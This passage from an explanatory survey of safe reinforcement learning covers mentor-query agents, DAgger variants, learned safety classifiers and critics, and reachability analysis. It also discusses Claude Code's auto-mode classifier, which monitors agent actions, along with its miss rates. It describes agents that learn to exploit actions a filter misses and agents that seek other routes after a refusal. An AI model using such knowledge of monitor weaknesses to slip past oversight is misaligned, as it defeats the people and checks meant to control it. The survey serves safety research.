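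The algorithm is similar to the 2024 one. It works for reward as well as safety because the agent never observes the probabilities of catastrophe, so its behaviour can't depend on them. The same run therefore meets the safety bound for every definition of catastrophe that satisfies local generalization. Plaut and colleagues choose definitions that capture the chance of moving to states the mentor would not have reached. The agent then rarely strays from the mentor's path, and if it does, it loses at most one unit of reward per step. Its total regret is at most T + 1 times the bound on the added risk. Since that bound approaches zero, the average regret per step does too.

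According to Plaut and colleagues, earlier guarantees for agents with a mentor in such problems assumed a finite number of states, so an agent with enough time could ask about all of them. Their own result allows infinitely many states, but the number of questions depends heavily on n, the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. The bound on questions grows in proportion to T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). If all other factors in the bound equalled 1, the agent would ask in the following share of steps:

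| Dimensions | In a run of 1 million steps | In a run of 1 trillion steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 10% | 1% |
| 10 | 53% | 28% |
| 100 | 93% | 87% |

The share of steps on which the agent asks for advice always approaches zero, but with 100 dimensions the agent would still be asking almost constantly after a trillion steps. This is because it needs advice from across the space of possible states, which takes far more questions when the space has many dimensions. Plaut and colleagues suggest that demonstrations recorded in advance could greatly reduce the number of questions.

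They say the algorithm is not ready for practical use. It asks questions too often, needs a lot of computation, and has to measure exactly how similar two states are. In practice, measuring this would require a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has built.

### Learning when to hand over to an expert

Roboticists were looking for a signal for when a learner should ask for help well before these theorems. Many started from DAgger, an imitation learning method in which the learner controls the machine, the expert records what it would have done in each state, and the learner trains on all the records so far. This lets the learner practise recovering from its own mistakes, but the expert has to label every state. Zhang and Cho add that constant labelling exhausts human drivers, and that people drive poorly when the car does not respond to their steering.

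SafeDAgger, a 2016 method, gives the expert control when a second network predicts that the learner's steering will differ from the expert's by more than a fixed threshold, about 2.5% of the full steering range. The expert labels only the frames from these moments, and both networks then train on the enlarged dataset.

In a racing simulator, SafeDAgger added 30,000 labelled frames in each of the first two rounds of training and 10,000 in the third. DAgger collected up to 390,000 frames per round. Zhang and Cho count each collected frame as a query, so by their count SafeDAgger needed 13 to 39 times fewer queries in each round. But the DAgger learner trained on only 70,000 of its frames in total, chosen at random, so the expert could have skipped labelling the rest. SafeDAgger also learned much faster when both learners trained on the same number of frames, which is a fairer comparison. After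 the third round, the SafeDAgger learner completed its laps without leaving the road or hitting another car.

SafeDAgger also reduced how often the expert had to drive. Before the first round, when the learner had only copied recorded driving, the learner and expert together already drove without failures. The expert drove 7.1% of the time on an empty road and 10.8% in traffic, and its share fell with each round. The expert was a program that could take over instantly. In one additional run, the network predicted deviations a second in advance, which would give a human time to respond, and the results were similar.

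### Deviation is not danger

A small steering error is harmless in the middle of an empty road but can cause a crash next to a wall. *DropoutDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2017) therefore argues that any single threshold for deviation is too strict far from danger or too loose close to it. SafeDAgger also compared only steering, so a learner that drove straight at a stationary car without braking would count as agreeing with an expert that drove straight and braked.

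Menda and colleagues suggest that the learner's uncertainty is a better signal. Experts usually stay well away from danger, so a state unlike any in their demonstrations is more likely to be dangerous. *DropoutDAgger* measures uncertainty by running the learner's network several times with random parts switched off. The learner may act only if enough of the resulting actions are close to the expert's.

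Their next method, *EnsembleDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2018), trains several networks on the same demonstrations and measures how much their proposed actions vary. The actions tend to vary more in unfamiliar states. The learner may act only if this variation, called its *doubt*, is below one threshold and the distance between the networks' average action and the expert's action is below another.

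Menda and colleagues compared the two conditions on a simulated pendulum, setting the thresholds so that both let the learner act in the same share of states. With the doubt threshold, these states lay close to the ones the expert had labelled, whereas with the deviation threshold they were scattered, and some were in dangerous regions where the learner matched the expert by chance. The comparison used the learner's true deviation from the expert, so a more accurate predictor of deviation would not have solved the problem.

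On a simulated running robot, the doubt threshold also produced better learners for the same loss in joint performance of learner and expert. The task had no defined failures, so Menda and colleagues used joint performance as a substitute for safety. However, in an earlier test where a simulated car had to find its way out of a room using noisy distance sensors, the deviation rule was as safe as *DropoutDAgger*, although its learner performed worse.

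A familiar state can also be dangerous. A robot may pass through a narrow doorway every day, but a small error there can still cause a collision. Menda and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which is one reason to keep the limit on deviation alongside the doubt threshold. But the limit requires the expert's action even in familiar states, so the combined rule doesn't reduce queries during an episode, and they were not trying to reduce them. With the doubt threshold alone, the learner needs the expert only in unfamiliar states. The 2024 algorithm of Plaut and colleagues uses a similar signal, the distance to earlier advice, and explicitly assumes that risk changes only gradually with distance.

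Menda and colleagues name two early successors to their approach. HG-DAgger adapted it to human experts and real vehicles and added a way to set the thresholds, while BAgger was an attempt to combine the approach's safety with SafeDAgger's smaller number of queries. In more recent work, such as the experiments of Cai and colleagues and of Teegavarapu and colleagues, people decide when to take over, so the learner doesn't need to predict when it will need help. UniIntervene, from 2026, returns part of that decision to a trained model, which detects stalled progress rather than danger.

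## Classifiers and critics that predict which actions are unsafe

Once someone has labelled enough actions, a neural network can take over the labelling, as the Blocker did in the Atari games. The network can label an action in a fraction of a second and work without breaks, but it needs examples of danger to learn from. A *classifier* learns from actions that someone has labelled safe or unsafe. A *safety critic* learns from failures that have happened, and gradually gives higher risk scores to the actions that led up to them.

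### Training on labelled actions

Each training example for a classifier consists of a state s, an action a and a label y, which is 1 if the action is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. The network outputs a score p between 0 and 1, and training reduces the average of

−y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p).

For an unsafe action with score p, this loss is −log p, so a score of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1 and a score of 0.1 gives about 2.3. With enough data, the score approaches the share of similar actions that the overseer labelled unsafe.

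The designer then chooses a threshold score above which the filter blocks an action. Suppose a missed unsafe action does 99 times as much damage as a needless block. Blocking is then worthwhile whenever the probability that the action is unsafe exceeds 1%, because at 1% the expected damage is the same either way (0.01 × 99 = 0.99 × 1). This calculation works only if the scores are accurate probabilities. Neural networks' scores often aren't, so designers usually adjust the threshold by trial and error.

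Safe and unsafe states can look almost the same in camera images, for example when a robot is just short of a ledge and when it is already over it. *Enhance Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025) therefore adds a *contrastive* loss to an *autoencoder*, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and reconstructs the image from them. The loss compares two images at a time. If both are safe or both are unsafe, the loss is the squared distance d² between their compressed versions. If only one is safe, the loss is α − d², or zero once d² exceeds the constant α. Training therefore moves the compressed versions of images with the same label closer together and separates those with different labels, even if the images look alike.

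ADVICE (adaptive shielding with a contrastive autoencoder) uses the same kind of network on state-action pairs, so its shield can check an action before the agent takes it. A contrastive loss makes better use of labels but still requires them.

### One label for a whole attempt

Labelling every step takes a lot of time. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) instead uses one label per segment, which can be as long as a whole attempt at the task. The evaluator marks a segment unsafe if anything unsafe happens in it. "Unsafe" here means harmful in itself, such as a collision, so the method learns to detect failures, and a separate learning algorithm must learn to avoid them.

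The label doesn't show which step was the unsafe one. In principle, the probability that a segment is safe is the product of the probabilities that each of its steps is safe. But over 1,000 steps with a probability of 0.99 each, this product is only about 0.00004, and such tiny numbers make training unstable. Chirra and colleagues therefore give every step the label of its segment and train an ordinary classifier. Its ideal estimate of the probability that a step is safe is

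g / (g + b),

where g is how often the step occurs in safe segments and b is how often it occurs in unsafe ones.

An unsafe step never occurs in a correctly labelled safe segment, so it scores 0. A harmless step that occurs 30 times in safe segments and 10 times in unsafe ones scores 0.75, and the classifier correctly classifies it as safe. But if a robot usually passes through a certain doorway shortly before a collision, the doorway might occur in 5 safe segments and 20 unsafe ones. It would then score 0.2 and be wrongly classified as unsafe. With correct labels and enough data, the ideal classifier's only mistakes are safe steps classified as unsafe, but a real network trained on limited data can also classify unsafe steps as safe.

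Chirra and colleagues used the learned labels to train agents with an algorithm for constrained decision processes, which limits expected failures but doesn't block actions. In 7 of 11 benchmark tasks, the agents came within 80% of the best agent's performance when trained with the true failure labels. In a task where a simulated car drove in circles, the average reward was 9.4 compared with 14.3, because the classifier was too cautious.

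One label per attempt was enough for seven of the tasks. The other four needed a label for every step because they contained small obstacles that the robot touched only briefly. A driving simulator also needed a label for every step, because an untrained driver was so dangerous that every long segment would have been unsafe. A script with access to the true failure set produced all the labels, so the experiments don't show how well the method works when people make labeling mistakes.

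### From a crash back to its cause

A safety critic needs only a failure detector, such as the switch in the car's bumper. Let I(s) be 1 if state s is in the failure set and 0 otherwise. The critic estimates a function Q that satisfies

Q(s, a) = I(s) + (1 − I(s)) × γ × expected Q(s′, a′),

where s′ is the next state, a′ is the action that the policy chooses there, and γ is a discount factor. In a failure state, Q is 1. In any other state, it is γ times the average score of what comes next. If γ is 1, Q is the probability that the agent will ever fail. A smaller γ gives less weight to distant failures.

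Suppose the car from the earlier example coasts for one second at 10 m/s when it is 20 m from the wall, and then brakes as hard as it can. With γ = 0.9, the correct scores are:

| State | Action | Correct score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 m from the wall, 10 m/s | coast | 0.9 × 0.81 ≈ 0.73 |
| 10 m from the wall, 10 m/s | brake | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 |
| 2 m from the wall, 6 m/s | brake | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 |
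| at the wall | – | 1 |

The critic learns these scores from the bottom up. Suppose it already gives the correct score of 0.9 for the third row but only 0.2 for the second. An update takes the recorded transition from 10 m to 2 m and computes a target:

0 + (1 − 0) × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

The loss is the squared difference between the estimate and the target, (0.2 − 0.81)². If the update moves the estimate halfway to the target, the new score is 0.505. The target for the next update to the first row is then 0.9 × 0.505 ≈ 0.45. After enough updates, coasting at 20 m gets a high score too. In practice, the algorithm computes targets with a slightly outdated copy of the network, so that the targets don't shift with every update.

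If the training data contain no failures, I(s) is always 0, and the equation is satisfied by a critic that scores every action 0 and so classifies every action as safe.

The score also depends on the policy. Braking at 20 m is safe because the car can still stop. But if the policy would then accelerate into the wall, the critic correctly predicts a crash after braking too. A critic trained on a reckless policy's behaviour can therefore cause many safe actions to be blocked.

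### SQRL and its four assumptions

In 2020, Srinivasan and colleagues addressed this problem with safety Q-functions for reinforcement learning (SQRL), a method that trains the critic on the behaviour of a policy whose actions the critic filters. Once the critic blocks unsafe follow-up actions, it no longer rates a safe action as dangerous because of them.

SQRL first pre-trains the agent on an easier task in a setting where failures are acceptable, such as a simulator. There, the agent tries actions with scores just below the threshold, because these show most clearly where the boundary between safe and unsafe lies. The agent then learns a harder task with the critic as a filter. It draws several actions from the policy, discards those with scores above the threshold and chooses among the rest. If none remain, it takes the action with the lowest score.

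Srinivasan and colleagues prove that every policy in the second phase keeps its discounted probability of failure below the threshold ε, under four assumptions:

1. After pre-training, the critic's scores are exactly right for every state and action the agent has experienced.
2. Every action has either no chance of leading directly to failure or a chance greater than ε. With a threshold of 5%, an action with a 1% chance of causing an immediate crash would violate this.
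3. The pre-training data cover all the states and actions that occur in the second phase.
4. In every state outside the failure set, at least one action has some chance of leading to another state outside it.

The car violates the fourth assumption when it is 2 m from the wall and moving at 6 m/s. In a world without randomness, this assumption rules out doomed states, because the agent could always move from one harmless state to another. That removes much of what makes labelling an action harder than recognising a failure. The proof needs these assumptions, but the experiments weren't designed to satisfy them, so their results are better evidence than the proof of how the method works in practice.

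In one experiment, an agent could reach its goal by crossing a narrow bridge between two lava pits or by taking a longer, safer route. Random disturbances could push it off the bridge. With a threshold of 0.2 it crossed the bridge, and with 0.05 it went around. SQRL agents fell in about 1% of attempts while learning this task. A simulated four-legged robot that had practised running at 0.3 m/s fell about 5% of the time while learning to run at 0.4 m/s, and the same learner without a critic fell about three times as often. In a third task, where a robot hand had to rotate a cube, SQRL dropped the cube least often, but the learner without a critic did the task better.

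These figures exclude failures during pre-training. Srinivasan and colleagues also adjusted the threshold and the discount factor during that phase, because adjusting them on the real task would be unsafe.

### Overestimating risk on purpose

A critic's errors matter most when the agent chooses the action with the lowest estimated risk. Suppose 100 actions all have a true risk of 10%, and the critic's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The lowest estimate will be around 2.5%, so the chosen action looks safe mainly because the critic underestimated its risk.

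Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, counter this by adding a term to the critic's loss:

α × (average Q over recorded actions − average Q over the current policy's actions).

Reducing this term lowers the scores of actions in the training data and raises the scores of actions that the current policy tends to choose. The two effects cancel out if the policy still behaves as it did when the data were collected. If it now tends to choose actions that are rare in the data, the scores of those actions rise. The constant α sets the strength of this effect.

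The threshold also adapts to recent failures. If χ is the allowed probability of failure per episode and V is the average number of failures per episode in the last round of training, the threshold is (1 − γ)(χ − V). For example, if γ = 0.99, χ = 0.03 and V = 0.01, the threshold is 0.0002. If the agent fails more often than the limit allows, the threshold becomes negative and no action can pass, because an estimated probability of failure can't be below zero. In practice, the program draws 100 actions and takes the one with the lowest score, even if that score is above the threshold.

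Bharadhwaj and colleagues also limit how much the policy can change in one update, and prove an upper bound on the new policy's probability of failure. Apart from sampling error, the bound is

χ − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2δ) γ e/(1 − γ)²,

where Δ measures how much the critic overestimates risk, δ limits the policy change, and e measures how much the new policy's actions change the risk in the worst state. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the last term is about 1,400 × e. Unless e is tiny or the critic overestimates risk a lot, the bound is above 1 and says nothing. It does show why both caution and small policy changes should help.

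In five simulated robot tasks, conservative critics cut the failure rate by up to half compared with earlier methods, with similar or better task performance. Two of the other methods also reached almost no failures by the end, but took longer. Some failures occurred even when the allowed probability of failure was zero, because the critic was inaccurate at the start. Failures per episode fell below the chosen limit after about 500 episodes. Bharadhwaj and colleagues acknowledge that an agent must fail a few times if it learns about danger only from its own failures.

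### Recovery RL: learning a fallback policy too

*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna et al., 2020) reduces failures during learning by supplying examples of them beforehand. A simple program steers the robot into obstacles from different starting points, or the robot demonstrates mistakes while a person supervises. These examples don't have to show how to do the task, so data from other tasks in the same environment would also work.

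The examples are used to train a critic and a *recovery policy*, which chooses actions with low critic scores. A separate *task policy* then learns the task without accounting for safety. If the critic scores an action proposed by the task policy above the threshold, the recovery policy chooses the action instead. The critic and both policies keep learning from the agent's experience.

Each record for the task policy contains the action that policy proposed, even if the recovery policy replaced it. When the researchers recorded the executed action instead, the agent rarely completed its task. This agrees with Krasowski and colleagues' results for action replacement.

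Thananjeyan and colleagues scored each method by dividing its successes by its failures, after adding 1 to both counts to avoid dividing by zero. Recovery RL scored 2 to 20 times higher than the next best method in six simulated tasks, and 3 times higher on a surgical research robot that had to move its tip to within 2 mm of a target without touching obstacles. The robot experiment had only three runs per method. The ratio doesn't show how many failures occurred, and the count excludes failures in the prepared examples.

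In a task of lifting a block without toppling others, all methods received 20,000 recorded steps in advance, but Recovery RL also worked well with only 1,000. It did much worse without any advance training, while stopping the updates during the task made less difference.

In most tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when a failure happened, so the critic had detected the danger but the recovery policy had failed to avoid it. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest that the system could call a human at that point if recovery is hard to learn. But the human might have very little time to respond.

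The recovery policy did better in the block tasks when it used a learned model of the dynamics to plan ahead. The researchers suggest that planning made it less sensitive to errors in the critic. The version without planning learns to reduce the critic's score directly, so it can choose actions that the critic wrongly scores as safe.

### Later critics and shields

Discounting makes it hard to separate safe states from doomed ones that are still far from failure. Sue, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter*, give their critic a positive reward of at most 1 for each step outside the failure set, and a penalty of 1/(γᵗ(1 − γ)) for a failure at step t. The penalty grows with time just fast enough to cancel the discounting. With γ = 0.9, a future failure always subtracts at least 10 from the value of the present state, and the rewards for the steps before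 it add less than 10. In theory, values are therefore positive for all safe states and negative for all doomed ones.

The penalty can become very large. With γ = 0.9, the penalty for a failure at step 100 is about 380,000, which may be hard for a network to learn accurately. Sue and colleagues limit the length of an episode to keep the penalty bounded. Because a trained critic won't match the theory exactly, they also recommend raising the threshold above zero. They report that this kept the system safe despite errors in the critic, in tests that included a real soft robotic limb.

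By 2026, researchers were also updating shields during training. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a shield that learned the dynamics from data allowed about as many safety violations as an "oracle" shield in most test environments. The oracle shield blocked less and generally let the agent explore more freely. An agent without a shield was generally less safe, despite a large penalty for violations, because it earned rewards more often than it received penalties. Updates to the learned shield temporarily reduced performance in three environments.

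*Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the idea to agents that adapt to a new task by using a record of their recent experience, without changing their network's parameters. The shield therefore has to work while the agent's behaviour changes.

### How small error rates add up

Suppose 1% of an agent's proposals are unsafe and its filter misses 1% of those. The probability of a missed unsafe action is then 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 per step. If errors are independent, the probability of at least one in a 1,000-step episode is

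1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%.

Over 1,000 episodes of training, the filter would miss about 100 unsafe actions. To reduce the risk to 1% per episode, it would have to miss only about one unsafe action in 1,000.

If the same filter blocks 5% of safe actions, it blocks about 50 of the 990 safe proposals in each episode, along with about 10 unsafe ones. A human who checked every block would find that roughly five out of six were false alarms.

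Showing that a filter's miss rate is low takes many unsafe examples. If a filter catches all of 300 new, randomly chosen unsafe actions, a tester can be 95% confident that it misses no more than 1%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 examples. The Atari Blocker learned from only 120 catastrophic examples in Pong, but catching 120 new ones would only rule out miss rates above about 2.5% at the same confidence level.

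### Why a tested filter can do worse in use

The miss rate from a test applies only to the kinds of proposals in the test. A learning agent's proposals change as its policy changes. Chirra and colleagues note that this takes the agent into states missing from the classifier's training data, where it is more likely to be wrong. Suppose 10% of unsafe proposals now come from an unfamiliar area where the classifier misses half of them, and it still misses 1% elsewhere. The overall miss rate rises to 5.9%, and the risk of at least one miss in a 1,000-step episode rises from 9.5% to about 45%.

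Reward can make this worse. Suppose an agent has 100 unsafe actions that all earn more reward than any safe one, and the filter misses only one of them. If the agent chooses among these actions at random, 1% of its choices get through. Once it has learned from reward to prefer the missed action, almost all its unsafe proposals get through, although the filter hasn't changed.

This happened in Road Runner, but it is unclear how common the problem is, because experiments with safety critics usually count failures. A count doesn't show whether the agent reached an unfamiliar state by accident or learned to go there because it was rewarding.

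The arithmetic can also overestimate the risk. If penalties or corrections teach the agent to propose fewer unsafe actions, the filter has fewer chances to miss one. When outcomes are random, some missed actions also do no harm, because an action counts as unsafe if even one of its possible outcomes is doomed.

### How well the remedies work

One remedy is to train several critics and treat an action as riskier when they disagree. Bharadhwaj and colleagues compared such an *ensemble* with their single conservative critic. Both eventually reached almost no failures, but the conservative critic did so much sooner. An ensemble also can't detect an error that all its critics share, and shared errors are likely if the critics trained on the same incomplete data.

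Another approach is to ask for labels in unfamiliar states. Chirra and colleagues convert each state into a short binary code that similar states tend to share, and count how often each code has appeared in labelled data. If an attempt contains enough new codes, the evaluator labels it. With about 2,000 queries for each method, this worked better than choosing attempts at random or those where the classifier was least certain. The comparison used simulated labels and three runs per method. The number of queries also falls automatically as the agent runs out of new states to visit. However, the evaluator labels an attempt only after it ends, so the labels can't prevent a failure the first time the agent enters an unfamiliar state.

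Designers can also correct the labels and retrain the classifier, which worked well in Road Runner once the agent had exposed the mistakes. In Recovery RL, updating during learning helped less than training in advance, at least in the one task where Thananjeyan and colleagues tested both.

Lowering the risk limit is the most direct remedy. In Bharadhwaj and colleagues' experiments, stricter limits consistently reduced failures but slowed learning. They didn't prevent early failures, because a limit can't correct a critic that gives a dangerous action a low risk score. Limiting policy changes may help by keeping the agent closer to familiar behaviour.

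### Approving the actions of language-model agents

Some language model agents now run commands and edit files on a user's computer. A classifier for such an agent has no fixed failure set to learn, because the same action, such as deleting a folder, can be what one user asked for and a disaster for another. People also disagree about particular cases, as they do with other safety labels.

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked users to approve most commands and edits. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accepted 93% of these requests, and many stopped paying close attention. In auto mode, a language model acts as a classifier and approves or blocks actions in the user's place. Claude Code automatically allows actions that only read files or edit files inside the user's project. The classifier checks the rest, including most shell commands.

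The classifier replaces the failure set with more than twenty rules about what to block, such as irreversible deletion or sending internal data outside the company. It also has exceptions to these rules and instructions for judging whether the user authorised an action. For example, if a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches" of a project, the classifier should block it from deleting branches on a shared server, because the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

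The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons about the case before deciding. Anthropic published error rates for both:

| | Needless blocks, 10,000 real actions | Misses, 52 real dangerous actions | Misses, 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
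| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the needless blocks but roughly triples the misses. Roboticists usually prefer the opposite, accepting more needless blocks to get fewer misses. The tradeoff makes more sense here if users would otherwise turn off all checks. Anthropic says that auto mode is a substantial improvement for those users but arguably a step backwards for people who review every action carefully.

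The 17% figure represents about nine misses among 52 actions, so the true rate for similar actions could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The examples came from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so they leave out dangerous actions that nobody noticed. Anthropic didn't publish how often its agents propose dangerous actions. If the rate were one in 1,000, a session with 1,000 actions would have about a 16% chance of at least one miss.

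In most of the cases Anthropic examined where the classifier missed a dangerous action, it identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might say "clean up the PR" without agreeing to overwrite the history of a shared project. Anthropic also tested a version that received only the agent's actions, without the user's messages. This version missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had clearly requested.

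When auto mode refuses an action, it gives the agent a reason but no correction. The agent then looks for another way to do the task, so a needless block usually leads to only one more attempt. After three refusals in a row or 20 in total, the program stops and asks the user.

In August 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default on several plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous request among ordinary ones. The testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous requests, and those who had already seen at least 50 requests refused only about 5%. Auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the full set of dangerous commands.

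The testers refused only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. They were working in an artificial environment on projects that weren't their own, so they had less reason to be careful than someone protecting their own files. The result still suggests that pairing the classifier with an inattentive human would add little protection.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of flagged sessions with auto mode. Users weren't assigned to the two modes at random, so differences in their tasks may explain part of the gap.

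Between March and August, Anthropic gave the classifier more information, such as whether a code repository was public and whether a command would discard unsaved work. Its miss rate on a set of synthetic dangerous actions fell from 12% to 7%. The announcement doesn't include a new rate of needless blocks, so it is unclear whether the classifier also became more restrictive.

Results can be much worse when requests are ambiguous. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises an outside test with 128 system administration scenarios, which varied in features such as how many objects a command could affect. Auto mode missed 115 of 142 unsafe actions (81%) and needlessly blocked 22 of 111 safe ones (20%). This may be partly because some actions, such as edits inside the project, never reach the classifier. But even among the types of action it does check, auto mode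 missed 70% of the unsafe ones and blocked 32% of the safe ones. The exact figures are somewhat uncertain, because another language model judged which actions were unsafe, with human verification, and this summary is second-hand.

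## Computing the safe actions from a model by reachability analysis

Classifiers and critics learn about danger from examples. If the failure set and the dynamics are known, *reachability analysis* can calculate which actions are safe, with no need for labels or crashes. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, 2026) describes Hamilton–Jacobi reachability as the most general version for machines with nonlinear dynamics. This version grew out of the mathematics of pursuit and evasion.

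### The safety value of a state

The calculation starts from a *safety margin*, a number for each state that is negative inside the failure set and grows with distance from it. For the car, the margin is the gap to the wall in metres. The simulated car can drive through the wall, so the gap can be negative, which means the car has crashed. If the car stops with its bumper just touching the wall, the margin is zero, which by the usual convention counts as safe.

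The margin describes only the present. To judge a state, the program needs the smallest margin the agent will ever have from then on if it acts as safely as possible. This number is the *safety value* V(s), and it satisfies

V(s) = min{ margin(s), max over a of V(s′) },

where s′ is the state that follows s under action a. The smallest margin from now on is either the present one or the smallest one after the next step, whichever is lower. The agent can't change the present margin, but it can choose the action that leads to the highest value.

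The safe set consists of the states with V(s) ≥ 0, from which some policy avoids failure forever. From any other state, every policy ends in failure. In the Bellman equation for reward, later rewards can make up for an early loss, but nothing can make up for a crash here because this equation takes a minimum instead of a sum.

### The car on a small grid

As before, the car can brake at 4 m/s² and chooses an action once a second. The grid contains speeds of 0, 4, 8 and 12 m/s and gaps at every even number of metres, including some beyond the wall. In one second of full braking, the car slows from 12 to 8 m/s over 10 m, from 8 to 4 m/s over 6 m, or from 4 m/s to a stop over 2 m.

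The program first sets the value of every state to its gap. It then applies the equation to the whole grid again and again, using the values from the previous pass. For the state 16 m from the wall at 12 m/s, this happens:

- *Start.* The value is 16.
- *Pass 1.* Braking leads to 6 m at 8 m/s, which has the value 6. Coasting leads to 4 m at 12 m/s, which has the value 4. Braking is better, so the new value is 6.
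- *Pass 2.* The value of 6 m at 8 m/s fell to 0 in the first pass, because braking from there takes up all 6 m. The new value is 0.
- *Pass 3.* The value of 6 m at 8 m/s has now fallen to −2, because the car would still be moving at 4 m/s when it reached the wall and would need another 2 m. The new value is −2.
- *Pass 4.* Nothing changes anywhere on the grid, so the program stops.

The car would therefore end up 2 m past the wall even if it braked fully from the start. The table shows the pass in which each state's value first becomes negative, or a dash if it never does.

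| Speed | 2 m | 4 m | 6 m | 8 m | 10 m | 12 m | 14 m | 16 m | 18 m | 20 m |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 m/s | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| 4 m/s | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| 8 m/s | 1 | 1 | 2 | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| 12 m/s | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | – | – |

The program finds the doomed region by working backwards from the wall. The first pass finds the states from which the car must crash within one second, the second pass finds those from which it must crash within two, and so on. The program needs about as many passes as there are seconds in the longest delay between a mistake and the resulting failure. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) uses a small car on a race track as its main example, and the values stopped changing once the calculation covered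 five seconds.

The smallest safe gaps are 2 m at 4 m/s, 8 m at 8 m/s and 18 m at 12 m/s, which are exactly the stopping distances v²/8. To see why, let b be the speed the car loses in each second of braking. In one second it travels v − b/2 metres, which equals

(v² − (v − b)²) / (2b).

These distances add up to v²/(2b) by the time the car stops, because the intermediate speeds cancel. The value of a state is therefore its gap minus v²/(2b). Derajić gives the same formula for a robot that approaches a wall and can brake at any moment.

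The starting values matter because the equation has more than one solution. It would also hold if every state had the value −1,000 (as long as no margin was lower), but the program would then label every state doomed. Starting from the margins and only lowering them leads to the highest solution, which is the correct one.

### Reading off labels and corrections

An action is safe if the value of the next state is zero or more. If it is unsafe, the correction is the action that leads to the highest value. With the car 20 m from the wall at 10 m/s, the oracle's answers are:

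| Action for one second | Next state | Value | Label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brake at 4 m/s² | 12 m, 6 m/s | 7.5 | safe, and the correction for the other two |
| Coast | 10 m, 10 m/s | −2.5 | unsafe |
| Accelerate at 4 m/s² | 8 m, 14 m/s | −16.5 | unsafe |

With exact values, this is a perfect oracle. Every state in the safe set has a safe correction, because V(s) can be zero or more only if at least one action leads to a state whose value is zero or more.

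The correction is the safest action, which isn't necessarily the one closest to what the agent proposed. Wang and colleagues warn that switching abruptly between the agent's action and this correction can cause chattering.

### Treating disturbances as an opponent

Real cars don't always brake equally well. Reachability analysis handles this by adding an imaginary opponent that chooses the disturbance d after seeing the agent's action:

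V(s) = min{ margin(s), max over a of min over d of V(s′) }.

Suppose patches of ice can reduce the car's braking by up to 1 m/s². The worst opponent always reduces it by the full 1 m/s², so the stopping distance becomes v²/6. At 10 m/s, the car needs 16.7 m to stop instead of 12.5 m, and its value at 20 m falls from 7.5 to 3.3.

The opponent can react to the agent's current choice but can't predict later ones. Derajić explains that a state safe against such an opponent is also safe against any disturbance with less information, including ice that is there by chance. The opponent can also represent another person or vehicle. But a car that assumes every pedestrian will run where they are hardest to avoid may never find a safe moment to pass. The engineer must also limit what the opponent can do, since no state is safe against an unlimited disturbance.

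### Why the grid stops at about six dimensions

With 100 grid points per dimension, the car's gap and speed require 10,000 cells. Three dimensions require a million cells, and six require a trillion. Storing a four-byte number for each of the trillion cells would take 4 terabytes. A drone's position, orientation, velocity and rotation rate already make up 12 dimensions.

The state of the race car that Wang and colleagues use has five dimensions, two for position and one each for heading, speed and turning rate. Their grid has 122 × 82 × 72 × 13 × 17 points, or about 159 million, even though it includes only 13 speeds. Finer grids also need shorter time steps. Halving the spacing in all five dimensions multiplies the number of points by 32 and roughly doubles the number of steps, so the calculation takes about 64 times longer.

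*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2017) called using the method directly intractable in most cases because of this exponential growth. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reported practical uses with at most six dimensions, and Wang and colleagues still give six as the limit on ordinary hardware. Derajić adds that even small problems take seconds to minutes to solve and that each solution holds for only one arrangement of obstacles. A robot that discovers a new obstacle would have to solve the problem again.

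The grid isn't exact either. In the car example, every next state happened to fall on a grid point. For a car at 10 m/s, the program would have to interpolate between the values for 8 and 12 m/s, which gives a stopping distance of 13 m instead of 12.5 m. This error is on the safe side because stopping distance rises faster and faster with speed. If the boundary curved the other way, interpolation would label some doomed states safe. A finer grid reduces these errors, but it also reduces the size of problem a computer can handle.

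A system can be split into smaller ones only if its dynamics have a suitable structure. Chen, Herbert and Tomlin (2016), in *Exact and Efficient Hamilton-Jacobi-based Guaranteed Safety Analysis via System Decomposition*, describe a way to do this without losing accuracy, and demonstrate it on a three-dimensional car and a six-dimensional drone. If a six-dimensional system splits into two three-dimensional parts, the grids need only two million cells in total. Other researchers train a neural network to approximate the value function, which gives up the guarantee. The methods below keep a guarantee but have other limitations.

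### Shields on a finite abstraction

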